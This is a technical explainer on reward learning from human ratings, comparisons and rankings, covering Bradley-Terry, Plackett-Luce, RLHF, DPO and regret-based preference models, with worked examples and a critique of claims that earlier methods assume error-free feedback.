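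Burchfiel and colleagues scored random walks across a satellite photograph divided into 1,350 squares, with a reward of 10 for road and −10 for trees. When they changed each score by a random amount of up to 100 per cent, nine walks were enough to learn a policy with almost 0.8 times the value of the best one. With 30 walks and scores rounded to five levels, the policy still had more than 0.8 times the best value. These results used five well-chosen features. With about 63,000 features extracted automatically from the image, the method still did well when scores were off by up to an eighth, but larger errors noticeably worsened its results. All the added errors were as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so the tests did not cover a rater who always marks down detours.

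El Asri and colleagues also applied the method to the appointment line. Real users had rated 1,734 calls from 1 to 10. A statistical model fitted to those ratings then scored simulated calls, and the method learned from up to 1,500 of these. The new policy took 4.8 turns per call, compared with 6.5 for a policy written by hand, and settled on slightly less suitable appointments. Its estimated satisfaction was 8.45, up from 8.27. No user rated the new policy, so this small gain is an estimate from the same model that supplied the training scores.

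### Choosing which attempts to have scored

Scoring takes a person's time, so it would help to show them only the most informative attempts. In principle, the robot could design these attempts, such as a run with many collisions and no cleaning. To do so, it would have to find a policy that produces a given set of feature totals. Burchfiel and colleagues proved that this problem is strongly NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

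*Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) avoided that problem by choosing among attempts the robot had already made. The robot picks the settings of a whole movement in advance and then carries it out, so it needs only one score for the result, which doesn't have to be divided among steps. The program learns to predict the person's rating from a few measurements of each attempt, such as the force at each fingertip.

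For the predictions they used a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that estimates the value of a new case from its similarity to known ones and also calculates how uncertain the estimate is. The similarity of two outcomes is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between their measurements in units fitted to the data. The program also estimates the size of the rater's random errors. Suppose it has a single rating of 1, expects ratings to vary by about 1, and puts the rater's typical error at 0.2:

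| Distance from the rated attempt | Predicted rating | Uncertainty | Uncertainty ÷ rater's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 5.0 |

After each round of practice, the program picks the attempt most likely to beat the best one rated so far. It requests a rating only if the person hasn't already rated that attempt and the ratio in the last column exceeds a threshold. With the threshold of 3 that Daniel and colleagues used on their robot, the program would not request ratings for the attempts at distances 0 and 0.5, because the rater's inaccuracy would obscure much of what a new rating could add.

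The robot had a five-fingered hand and no camera, and had to pick up a small cardboard box filled with metal bars and keep it upright. In each of three trials it made 150 attempts, and a person rated some of them on a scale from −1,000 to 1,000. The robot learned a good grasp with 6 ratings in the first trial and 12 in the second. In the third, a thumb joint broke after about 80 attempts and the grasp stopped working. The program then requested more ratings until the robot had found another way to hold the box, which brought the total to 27 ratings. A simple hand-written reward based on total force also taught the robot to lift the box, but not to keep it upright. The reward learned in the first trial later taught the robot to grasp a wooden pestle without any new ratings.

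A year later, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, changed how the program chooses which attempts to have rated. For each candidate, it compares how the policy would change after a plausible rating with how it would change without one. If the difference is small, it doesn't request the rating, even when the attempt's reward is very uncertain. In a simulation of swinging up a pendulum, this took fewer than half as many ratings as the earlier rule. A real robot learned the task with about eight ratings.

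These are very small numbers of ratings, but the researchers themselves were the raters, and they had chosen measurements that suited the tasks.

### Rating classes

Few people can say whether a grasp deserves 340 or 360. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the number with a short list of grades, such as "bad", "ok" and "good". The rater watches a clip lasting a second or two and picks a grade. A neural network assigns a reward to every step in the clip. The program adds up each clip's rewards, then rescales the totals so that the lowest in the data is 0 and the highest is 1.

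The program then sorts the clips by their predicted totals and places the boundaries between "bad", "ok" and "good" so that each class contains as many clips as the rater put in it, which means a strict rater and a lenient one get different boundaries. If a rater called five of ten clips bad, three ok and two good, the first boundary lies halfway between the fifth and sixth totals and the second halfway between the eighth and ninth.

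For a clip with total R, the probability of the grade between boundaries a and b is proportional to

exp(−k(R − a)(R − b))

where a larger k stands for a more reliable rater. The exponent is positive between the boundaries, highest at the midpoint and negative outside. With boundaries at 0.4 and 0.7 and k at 30, a clip with a total of 0.5 has a probability of 0.11 of being "bad", 0.87 of being "ok" and 0.02 of being "good". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the grade the rater actually chose, so it is 0.14 if she said "ok" and 3.7 if she said "good". In the second case, training raises the rewards of the steps in that clip.

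White and colleagues compared this rating method with learning from choices between pairs of clips. Twenty people each spent half an hour on both methods, in random order, teaching one of three simulated robots. They gave about 14 ratings a minute, compared with 8.7 choices. In the two tasks with a known reward, the agents trained on ratings did at least as well as those trained on choices. Participants found rating less demanding and less discouraging, though they liked the two methods equally.

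However, the participants had only two grades to choose from, so the study provides little evidence on whether a finer scale helps. One of the researchers tested this by training a simulated running robot with between two and eight grades, three times each. Three to seven grades worked better than two or eight.

### Grades as ordered categories

Grades have an order, but the distances between them are unknown. "Good" may be much closer to "ok" than "ok" is to "bad". The 2024 loss takes the order into account, because the probabilities inside it are lower for grades further from the predicted one. With five equal classes and k at 30, a clip in the middle of the fourth class has a loss of 1.7 if the rater chose the fifth and 5.3 if she chose the second. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, therefore overstated the problem when they wrote that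 this loss ignores the order and penalizes mistaking a 3 for a 4 as much as mistaking it for a 1. They added a second loss that treats the grade as a number, and their agents did better than the 2024 method's in six simulated tasks, with simulated ratings.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) raises a stronger objection. Because the 2024 formula peaks at the midpoint of a class, training pushes all "good" clips toward the same total, even if some are much better than others. Their method, R4, takes one trajectory from each class, ranks them by predicted return and penalises the squared difference between rank and grade. If the grades are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. Any reward that puts the classes in the right order has a loss of zero, so trajectories within a class can have different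 returns. Kharyal and colleagues proved that if the rater's grades contain no errors, her true reward is always among R4's solutions. The 2024 method can't guarantee this. R4 also did better in their study with human raters on two simulated robots, although results varied a lot between participants.

Statisticians have a standard model for such data, the *ordered logit*, which *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes in work on reward models. Each item has a hidden score s, and the probability that its grade is k or lower is

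P(grade ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(s − ζₖ))

The thresholds ζₖ need not be evenly spaced. With thresholds at −1 and 1, an item with a score of 0.5 is "bad" with probability 0.18, "ok" with 0.44 and "good" with 0.38. El Asri and colleagues had already used this kind of model to turn callers' ratings into scores. *WildReward* (2026) applies the same idea to chatbots, with four grades from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction.

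### What a scale requires of the rater

All these methods need a score of 4 to mean the same thing every time. If the cleaning robot's owner is in a good mood and adds two points to every run, her scores become 9, 5 and 9. She still prefers the same runs by the same margins, but the fitted weights change to +2.44 and −0.78. A collision now cancels the reward for about a third of a patch instead of half, so the robot has less reason to avoid the furniture. Adding a constant to the regression would fix this particular problem.

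It wouldn't help if her mood changed halfway through, or if two owners with different standards scored the same robot. The appointment-line model did not account for who was calling, so it treated a 7 from one caller the same as a 7 from any other. White and colleagues adjust the class boundaries for each rater, but keep them the same from her first clip to her last. They say tiredness and wandering attention might keep ratings from staying consistent, and leave the problem for later work.

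R4 can divide poor behaviour into several grades early in training and merge them into one as the agent improves. But this works only if the program has a record of the change. If the owner becomes stricter without recording it, a run she calls "ok" today may be better than one she called "good" last week, and the loss will then push the reward toward ranking the worse run higher.

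## How does an agent learn from comparisons and rankings?

If a good mood raises all the cleaning robot owner's scores equally, it doesn't change which of two runs she picks, so it doesn't affect an algorithm that learns from her choices. But the algorithm needs many choices to infer how much better one run is than another.

### From a choice to a probability

Suppose the owner watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one. A reward model assigns a number to every step, and adding up the numbers gives each clip a total, R₁ or R₂. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns these totals into a probability. It gives each option a positive strength, and the chance of choosing an option is its share of the combined strength. Since totals can be negative, the strength of a clip is exp(R):

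P(1 beats 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(R₁) gives

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

so only the difference between the totals matters. If they are equal, the probability is 0.5. A lead of 1 raises it to 0.73, and a lead of 3 to 0.95. Elo ratings in chess predict the winner of a game in the same way.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the owner's actual choices as probable as possible. It does so by minimising the *cross-entropy loss*, which for one comparison is

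−[μ₁ ln P(1 beats 2) + μ₂ ln P(2 beats 1)]

Here μ₁ is 1 if she chose the first clip and 0 if she chose the second, and μ₂ is the reverse. For a tie, both are 0.5.

Suppose the current reward is +2 for a patch of dirt and −1 for a collision. In clip A the robot cleans two patches and hits a chair, for a total of 3. In clip B it cleans one patch and hits nothing, for a total of 2. The model assigns a probability of 0.73 to the owner choosing A. The loss is 0.31 if she chooses A and 1.31 if she chooses B.

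Suppose she chooses B. Training then reduces A's lead in proportion to 0.73, the probability the model had given to the clip she rejected. With a step size of 0.1, each weight falls by 0.073. A patch is now worth 1.93 and a collision −1.07, the probability of choosing A falls to 0.70, and the loss falls to 1.21. Both values fell because clip A had one more patch and one more collision than clip B, and we can't tell from a single choice which of them made her reject A. A choice between two clips with the same number of patches would help separate the two effects.

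### Rankings of three or more

The *Plackett-Luce model* extends the formula to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best option, then the best of those left, and so on. For three clips with totals a, b and c, the probability of the order A, B, C is

exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b) + exp(c)) × exp(b) / (exp(b) + exp(c))

If the totals are 3, 2 and 0, the first factor is 0.71 and the second 0.88, so this order has a probability of 0.62. With only two clips, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry.

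Some algorithms instead split a ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four clips gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36. This is convenient, but the pairs aren't independent evidence because they all come from one judgement. In the three-clip example, multiplying the three pairwise probabilities gives 0.61 instead of 0.62.

Both models belong to a family called *random utility models*, which goes back to a 1927 paper by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In these models, each option has a fixed value, but the person perceives that value plus a random amount and ranks the options by what she perceives. The result is Thurstone's model if the random amounts follow a normal distribution, and Plackett-Luce if they follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve.

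An algorithm can learn a ranking without being told which distribution applies. In *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026) assumed only that the distribution belongs to a broad class and that its variance stays below a known limit. They studied how many answers an algorithm needs to put a fixed set of options in order, ignoring swaps between options whose values differ by less than some tolerance. When each answer is a full ranking, halving a small tolerance takes about four times as many answers. The task is harder if the person names only the best option each time, because the algorithm then learns very little about options that almost never win.

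### Learning a reward from video clips

Xu and colleagues' list of papers that supposedly assumed error-free feedback included Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They used the Bradley-Terry loss to train neural networks on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. The agents never saw the true reward or the game score. The method is a loop:

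1. The agent practises, treating the reward model's output as its reward.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips from the recorded practice, each one to two seconds long.
3. A person picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". The program discards the "can't tell" answers.
4. The program fits the reward model to the comparisons, with a small allowance for mistaken answers.
5. The agent continues practising with the updated reward model, which produces new clips.

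In practice all of this happens at once, so training doesn't pause for answers. The first comparisons, which show the agent acting at random, made up a quarter of the total in the robotics tasks, and the rest came less and less often as training went on.

To choose which clips to show, the program trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons. It then drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three models disagreed most. Disagreement was only a rough guide to which pairs were useful to compare, and in some tasks this method worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

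Collecting comparisons throughout training mattered more. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the reward model was trained only on the behaviour of an untrained agent, and it was unreliable for the agent's later behaviour. In the table-tennis game Pong, one agent trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept up endless rallies.

Contractors gave most of the human answers, after receiving a one- or two-sentence description of each task. They were supposed to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. Each comparison took them three to five seconds, so a task required between half an hour and five hours of their time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

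#### Human answers and simulated ones

Christiano and colleagues also ran the same method with a simulated teacher that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, depending on the task.

The exception was Ant, a task with a simulated four-legged robot, where the human answers worked much better. People were instructed to favour clips in which the robot stood upright, which proved to be a useful intermediate goal. The task's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less effective.

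People gave 5,500 comparisons for each Atari game. The results were usually similar to or slightly worse than those from the same number of simulated comparisons, and often matched those from 40 per cent fewer simulated comparisons. Christiano and colleagues suggested that human error, disagreement between contractors and uneven working hours might explain this. In Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

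In the racing game Enduro, feedback from people produced a better agent than feedback from the simulated teacher. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so neither the score nor the simulated teacher's answers give it much to learn from. The human judges tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and their agent also outperformed one trained on the real score with A3C, a standard algorithm.

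Each human result comes from a single training run, while each simulated result is an average of three or five runs, so small differences between them mean little. One of the researchers replaced the contractors on two of the robotics tasks.

The method could also teach behaviour that has no ready-made reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour.

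### PEBBLE

Christiano and colleagues trained their agents only on recent experience, because rewards calculated with an older reward model might be out of date. This wasted most of the agents' experience. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) stored all of the agent's experience and recalculated the reward for every step each time the reward model changed, so the agent could keep learning from old attempts.

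PEBBLE also changes how training begins. An untrained robot mostly flails, and a comparison between two clips of flailing provides little information. A PEBBLE agent therefore starts by exploring without human feedback, earning a reward for reaching states unlike those in its memory, so that the first clips a person sees show varied behaviour. In most of their experiments, the researchers then asked the person to compare the pairs for which the reward model's prediction was closest to 50–50.

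With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated teacher, PEBBLE agents learned three simulated running and walking tasks as well as agents that used the same learning algorithm with the true reward. Lee and colleagues also tested their own version of the 2017 method. Even with 2,100 comparisons, its agents did worse than agents that used that method's learning algorithm with the true reward. The teacher in these experiments never made a mistake, but later studies tested PEBBLE with teachers that did.

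Lee and colleagues also trained some agents themselves. The one-legged robot learned its backflip from 50 comparisons instead of 900, although both teams showed the result on video and didn't score it. A two-legged robot had earned the maximum score on a hand-written walking reward while using only one leg. It learned to walk on both legs from 200 human comparisons.

### From robot clips to chatbot answers

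To apply the method to a language model, developers replace the clips with answers. The prompt is the state, and a whole answer is a single action. People compare answers to the same prompt, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, with the Bradley-Terry loss, to score each answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score well. A penalty discourages it from moving too far from the original model, because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those people have judged.

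This is the procedure most people mean by RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described a well-known version in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). Their judges ranked four to nine answers at a time, and the program split each ranking into pairs.

*Direct preference optimization*, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper of that name, removes the separate reward model. It starts from a mathematical fact about the penalised objective. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and λ is the weight of the penalty, the best possible policy is

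π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the original model and Z(x) is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + λ ln Z(x)

Calculating Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer. But both answers in a comparison have the same prompt, so the Z(x) term cancels when Bradley-Terry subtracts one reward from the other. The difference depends only on how much more or less likely each answer has become since training began. The language model can therefore learn from the comparisons directly, using the same cross-entropy loss.

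Suppose λ is 0.1 and training has made the preferred answer eight times as likely as before and the rejected one an eighth as likely. The implied difference in reward is 0.1 × (ln 8 + ln 8), or 0.42, which gives a probability of 0.60 that a person would choose the preferred answer. Further training on this pair would increase the difference in reward. Although the method skips a step, it makes the same assumption about how people choose.

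Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* that most methods for agents that learn from a fixed store of recorded behaviour still fit a reward or preference model first, then train the agent on it. Their method first learns a general description of where different behaviours lead, without any human feedback. It then uses the comparisons to search for the task that best explains people's choices. It also needs no separate reward model, but its loss is a rewritten form of the Bradley-Terry loss.

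### What do people compare?

All these methods for robots assume that a person prefers the clip with the higher total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argued that people judge something else. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a target, and two clips show it starting five steps away. In the first it takes two steps toward the target, and in the second it takes two steps away from it. Both clips total −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose between them at random, but most people would surely choose the first.

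Knox and colleagues proposed that people compare *regret*, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best possible. If the results of actions are predictable, the regret of a clip is

V*(start) − (total reward in the clip + V*(end))

where V* is the value of a state to an agent that acts perfectly from then on. Five steps from the target, V* is −5. The clip that moves closer ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3), or 0. The clip that moves back ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7), or 4. Putting these numbers into the Bradley-Terry formula, with lower regret counting as better, gives a probability of 0.98 that a person chooses the first clip.

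If actions have uncertain results, regret depends on the quality of the decision, not on luck. Under this model, buying a lottery ticket is a mistake even if the ticket wins, but someone comparing total rewards would prefer the clip with the winning ticket.

#### When mistakes are informative

Knox and colleagues also proved that choices based on total reward can leave out information the agent needs. Suppose the agent can do nothing, for a reward of 0, or take a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. It should gamble if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. With either prize, a person who compares total rewards and never makes a mistake prefers winning to doing nothing and doing nothing to losing, so her answers can't show the agent whether to gamble, however many she gives.

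If a person sometimes errs in the way Bradley-Terry describes, her mistakes provide the missing information, because she makes fewer of them when the difference between the clips' total rewards is larger. An algorithm that learns from total rewards can therefore depend on people being imperfect. Learning from regret avoids this problem because the person's preferences change with the prize even if she never errs. If the prize is 11, she prefers any clip in which the agent gambles, and if it is 9, she prefers the one in which it doesn't.

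Even if people make mistakes, their comparisons leave a second uncertainty about the reward, because adding the same number to the reward for every step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length. This matters when reaching a target ends the task. If the reward changes from −1 per step to +1, the agent does best by never reaching the target. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing early endings from their tasks. Choices based on regret also rule out such a reward, because regret changes when the best behaviour changes.

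#### Evidence from a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested their idea with Mechanical Turk workers, who learned to drive a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50, with smaller amounts for road surfaces, coins and roadblocks. The workers then chose between pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting the sheep, which left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

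Guessing at random would give a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. The total-reward model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, so the probability they gave to a person's actual choice was typically around 0.54 and 0.57, respectively. Regret predicted choices better but still left much of what people did unexplained. The evidence is more direct in pairs with the same difference in total reward, where people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position.

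The regret model produced a nearly perfect driver more often than the total-reward model when trained on about 90 choices or fewer, but both always produced one with about 180 or more. But the researchers had collected some of the choices specifically to help the total-reward model, which did worse than random driving without them.

Mistaking regret for total reward may do less harm than this suggests. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people compare regret but the algorithm assumes they compare total reward. The numbers it fits to each step are then advantages rather than rewards, measured against perfect behaviour instead of the agent's current behaviour. Every best action has an advantage of zero and every other action has less, so an agent that picks the highest number at each step still behaves correctly. However,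 the fit may add a constant to all the advantages, which can again discourage the agent from finishing.

The dispute matters less for chatbots if an answer is treated as a single action with nothing after it. Both answers then start from the same prompt, so V* cancels and the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. The dispute could matter more for chatbots trained on comparisons of whole conversations, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that, to their knowledge, developers hadn't yet widely adopted such comparisons.

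#### Changing the people instead of the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit whichever model the algorithm uses. In their first experiment, again with the delivery game, 124 people chose between clips. Some saw each clip's total reward, some saw its regret, and some saw neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but people who saw one chose more in line with it. This isn't a practical method, because a designer who could calculate the numbers wouldn't need people's choices.

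A second experiment taught one group to calculate regret and another to calculate total reward, with ten people in each group. Each trained group's choices fitted its model better than an untrained group's did. Training in regret also improved the rewards learned from people's choices, but training in total reward made them worse. When the researchers trained people on the delivery game and tested them on a different game, only the training in total reward still clearly affected their choices. They suspected that calculating regret had tired people out. The untrained group's choices were also already fairly close to what the regret model predicts, which left less room for improvement.

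The easiest approach was to change the question. Asking nine people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved their choices slightly toward total reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect.

These groups were small, but the results suggest that the wording of the instructions in earlier studies was important. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in it. This is close to asking which clip has the higher total reward, so the instructions may have led people to choose more as the algorithm assumed they would.

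### Ratings or comparisons?

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people gave more consistent comparisons than scores, though they reported no measurements of this. They also tested both formats with a simulated teacher, which gave either the better clip or the exact total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better even though the scores contained no errors, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that a network had trouble predicting them. On the Atari games, where the program had reduced every reward to little more than its sign, neither format was consistently better. Part of the advantage of comparisons therefore comes from how networks learn rather than from human judgement.

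Ratings aren't always faster than choices. White and colleagues' participants gave 14 ratings a minute but made only 8.7 choices. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per choice, which is 12 to 20 choices a minute. The task and the interface can therefore affect speed as much as the format does.

A faster answer also provides less information if it is less reliable. With two grades, as in White and colleagues' study, a rating and a choice can each carry at most one bit of information, the amount in the result of a fair coin toss. An answer that is right 80 per cent of the time carries 0.28 bits, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time carries 0.53. If ratings were right 80 per cent of the time and choices 90 per cent, choices would provide more information despite being slower, at 4.6 bits a minute against 3.9 for ratings. A longer scale can carry more,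 but only if people use it consistently.

Clip length involves a similar trade-off. Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent some time just understanding what was happening, so the researchers used the shortest clips that avoided this wasted time.

Ratings and comparisons can also produce conflicting preferences. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both for chatbot answers, and the preferences implied by the ratings disagreed with the direct comparisons about 60 per cent of the time. Some disagreement is unavoidable on a short scale, because two answers can earn the same grade even if a person prefers one. But people also tended to give detailed answers higher ratings, while favouring accuracy when they compared two answers side by side.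 Here the format seems to have changed what they were judging, and collecting more feedback in either format wouldn't resolve the conflict.

#### Turning ratings into comparisons

A program can also collect ratings and learn from the comparisons they imply. Ten rated clips give 45 pairs to compare, without taking any more of the trainer's time. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) does this with ratings that people give while they watch an agent act. It compares only moments within the same moving window of time, which reduces the effect of a trainer's changing standards.

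Suppose a trainer rates a good turn 0.8 and a hesitant one 0.6. Ten minutes later she expects more and rates the same two turns 0.5 and 0.3. A model that predicts the ratings themselves has to account for an early hesitant turn scoring higher than a late good one. Comparing ratings within each time window ranks the good turn higher both times. Unlike R4, this method doesn't need a record of when her standards changed. It treats ratings that differ by less than a set amount as a tie, so small movements of her hand don't turn into preferences.

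In three tasks in which the agent learned from images, this worked better than GUIDE, a method that predicts the ratings directly, as long as the feedback was good. A second version, meant for poorer feedback, trains a separate reward model for each person and takes a vote among the models on which behaviour is better. It did better than both GUIDE and a detailed reward written by experts. Both versions use the same window length and tie margin for everyone, although some trainers probably change their standards faster than others. Voting also can't correct a mistake that most trainers share, such as a dislike of detours.

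## Do these methods assume that people make no errors?

Xu and colleagues wrote of five earlier works that "they all assume human feedback is noiseless". In fact, the equations in four of them allow for noise, and the fifth, about a language game, nearly fits the description. Xu and colleagues also said that the five works deal only with explicit feedback, which is correct.

"Noiseless" can mean at least four things:

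- The model gives errors no probability, so it takes every label as the truth.
- The experiments use a simulated teacher that never errs.
- The model allows for errors but assumes they are equally likely, or equally large, whatever the person is judging.
- The model allows for random errors but ignores systematic ones.

The word ordinarily describes a model that assigns zero probability to errors. The other three are real limitations, but a paper's method can have all of them and still allow for people making mistakes.

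### Scores with errors built in

The earliest of the five works, from 2014, is the clearest example of a method that does not assume error-free feedback. In it, Daniel and colleagues wrote that people "have considerable noise in their ratings of actions", and gave this as their reason for learning a probabilistic model of the reward. The 2015 paper that Xu and colleagues cited repeats the remark and has a passage headed "Incorporating Human Error".

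Both papers model the rater's random errors as normally distributed with an average of zero. If two nearly identical grasps get ratings 40 points apart, the program can attribute the difference to rater error rather than to the grasps.

The 2015 method also allows for this error when it estimates whether a new rating would be useful. Suppose it predicts a rating of 500, with an uncertainty of 50, and puts the rater's typical error at 20. It then calculates how the policy would change after a rating of 530 or 470, rather than 550 or 450, because some of the spread would come from the rater's error and provide no information about the grasp.

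Daniel and colleagues programmed a rater to score a simulated reaching task with random errors. The true score was 1,000 at the target and fell by 100 for each unit of distance from it, and the program added errors with a standard deviation of 20. Learning was similar with a human rater.

El Asri and colleagues explicitly call the person who scores the attempts "error-prone". Their guarantee requires that errors average zero and that very large errors be rare. Errors can be larger for some attempts than for others, within a common limit. In their tests on random problems, however, the errors had the same distribution for every attempt.

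Their appointment-line experiment reveals less about human error, because the researchers had no information about how accurate the callers' ratings were, and said so.

### A language game

Wang, Liang and Manning (2016), in *Learning Language Games through Interaction*, built a game in which a player gets a computer to rearrange coloured blocks. The player types an instruction, such as "remove red", in any language she likes, including an invented one. The computer starts with no knowledge of the language. It lists the results of its interpretations, most likely first, and she picks the one she meant. The computer then changes the blocks to match and updates its estimates of what her words mean.

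The loss for each pick is the negative logarithm of the probability the computer gave the chosen result, plus a penalty that keeps the model simple. It has no term for mistaken picks. In an example from the paper, the computer is given the command "remove red" and assigns a probability of 0.8 to removing the red blocks and 0.1 to removing the cyan ones. If the player picks the red result, the loss is 0.22. If her finger slips and she picks the cyan one, the loss is 2.3, and the computer learns much more than it would have from the correct pick. It can interpret the slip only as evidence that "remove red" may mean removing cyan blocks.

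Of the five, this method comes closest to assuming error-free feedback. Even so, one mistaken pick changes the model only a little, and later picks can reverse the change. Players also had a reason to be careful, because a wrong pick moved the blocks the wrong way. The picks probably still included some mistakes, since they came from 100 Mechanical Turk workers who typed about 10,000 instructions in total.

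### Comparisons that may be wrong

Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, learned a reward from comparisons of whole trajectories. They mention the handling of "noisy preferences" as an advantage of their Bayesian version, which weighs possible rewards by how well they explain the person's choices. With n comparisons, a reward that gives the chosen trajectory a lead of d assigns the choice a probability of

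(n − 1)/n × [1 if d > 0, otherwise 0] + 1/n × 1/(1 + exp(−m × d))

where the researchers set m by hand. If d is negative, the reward contradicts the person's choice, and only the second part remains. With ten comparisons and m × d at −1, the probability is 0.1 × 0.27, or about 0.03.

So the formula allows for mistakes but makes them very unlikely. With n comparisons, the probability of a mistake in any one of them is at most 1/(2n), which is 5 per cent with ten comparisons and 0.5 per cent with a hundred. The expected number of mistakes in the whole set is therefore at most half, however many comparisons there are. A person who gets one comparison in ten wrong would make about ten mistakes in a hundred, and the method would strongly favour a reward that agrees with those mistakes. Wirth and colleagues chose the weights for a different purpose, which was to make agreement with one more comparison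 always count for more than a wider lead in the others.

They also tested a simpler version without probabilities. It adds up the leads of the chosen trajectories and counts negative leads double. If all the comparisons concern a single feature and the differences are the same size, the learned reward favours that feature only when more than two-thirds of the choices do. The method can therefore fail to learn the correct preference even when most of the answers are right.

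In these experiments, a program rather than a person compared the trajectories. It used their true total reward, and the description of the set-up mentions no added mistakes. Of the five works, the criticism of relying on a perfect simulated teacher applies best to this one. But the program's labels can still be wrong by the learner's measure, because the program added up rewards without discounting them, while the learner used a discount factor of 0.98. For example, the program would prefer a reward of 1.5 on step 50 to a reward of 1 at the start, although discounting reduces the later reward to about 0.55.

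Christiano and colleagues thought people would sometimes slip even on easy pairs, where plain Bradley-Terry makes mistakes almost impossible. They therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that an answer is random. Half of the random answers will be right by luck, so the model's probability of a choice becomes

0.9 × (the Bradley-Terry probability) + 0.05

and never falls below 5 per cent. This allowance makes a large difference when a person rejects a clip that the model considers much better. The table shows how strongly such an answer pushes the two totals together, where 1 is the strongest push that the plain model can give.

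| Lead of the rejected clip | Plain Bradley-Terry | With the 10 per cent allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.00 | less than 0.001 |

The answers most likely to be mistakes have the strongest effect under the plain model and almost none under the adjusted one. But under the adjusted model, a correct answer also has almost no effect if the reward model was badly wrong.

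Christiano and colleagues used a simulated teacher that never made mistakes. For tasks with a known reward, they defined success in terms of preferences that follow that reward exactly. Someone who read only those parts of the paper might conclude that the method assumes perfect answers.

Christiano and colleagues' account of earlier research may also explain why Xu and colleagues list these five works together. Christiano and colleagues describe "a long line of work" on learning from human ratings or rankings, and the last four works they name are the other four on Xu and colleagues' list, in the same order. They don't say there whether those works assumed error-free feedback.

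### TAMER, policy shaping and the four charges

TAMER doesn't model mistaken presses, so Xu and colleagues were fair to say that it doesn't specifically tackle mistakes. But it doesn't treat each press as exact either. If a trainer rewards the same move four times (+1 each) and punishes it once (−1), the prediction for that move heads toward the average, 0.6. Further ratings of the same move or similar ones dilute a single mistake.

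Griffith and colleagues' policy-shaping algorithm, Advise, accounts for mistakes directly by including a probability, C, that a label is right. They published it in 2013, but Xu and colleagues didn't cite it.

| Work | How the model treats a wrong label | Who or what gave the labels | Is error assumed to be the same whatever is judged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel and colleagues (2015) | As a normally distributed error of estimated size | The researchers, and a program that made random errors | Yes |
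| El Asri and colleagues | As a random error that averages to zero | A program that made random errors, and a model of users' ratings | In the tests, but not in the theory |
| Wang and colleagues | As the right answer | 100 paid players | The model has no error rate |
| Wirth and colleagues | As possible but very unlikely | A program using the true reward | No, errors are likelier in close comparisons |
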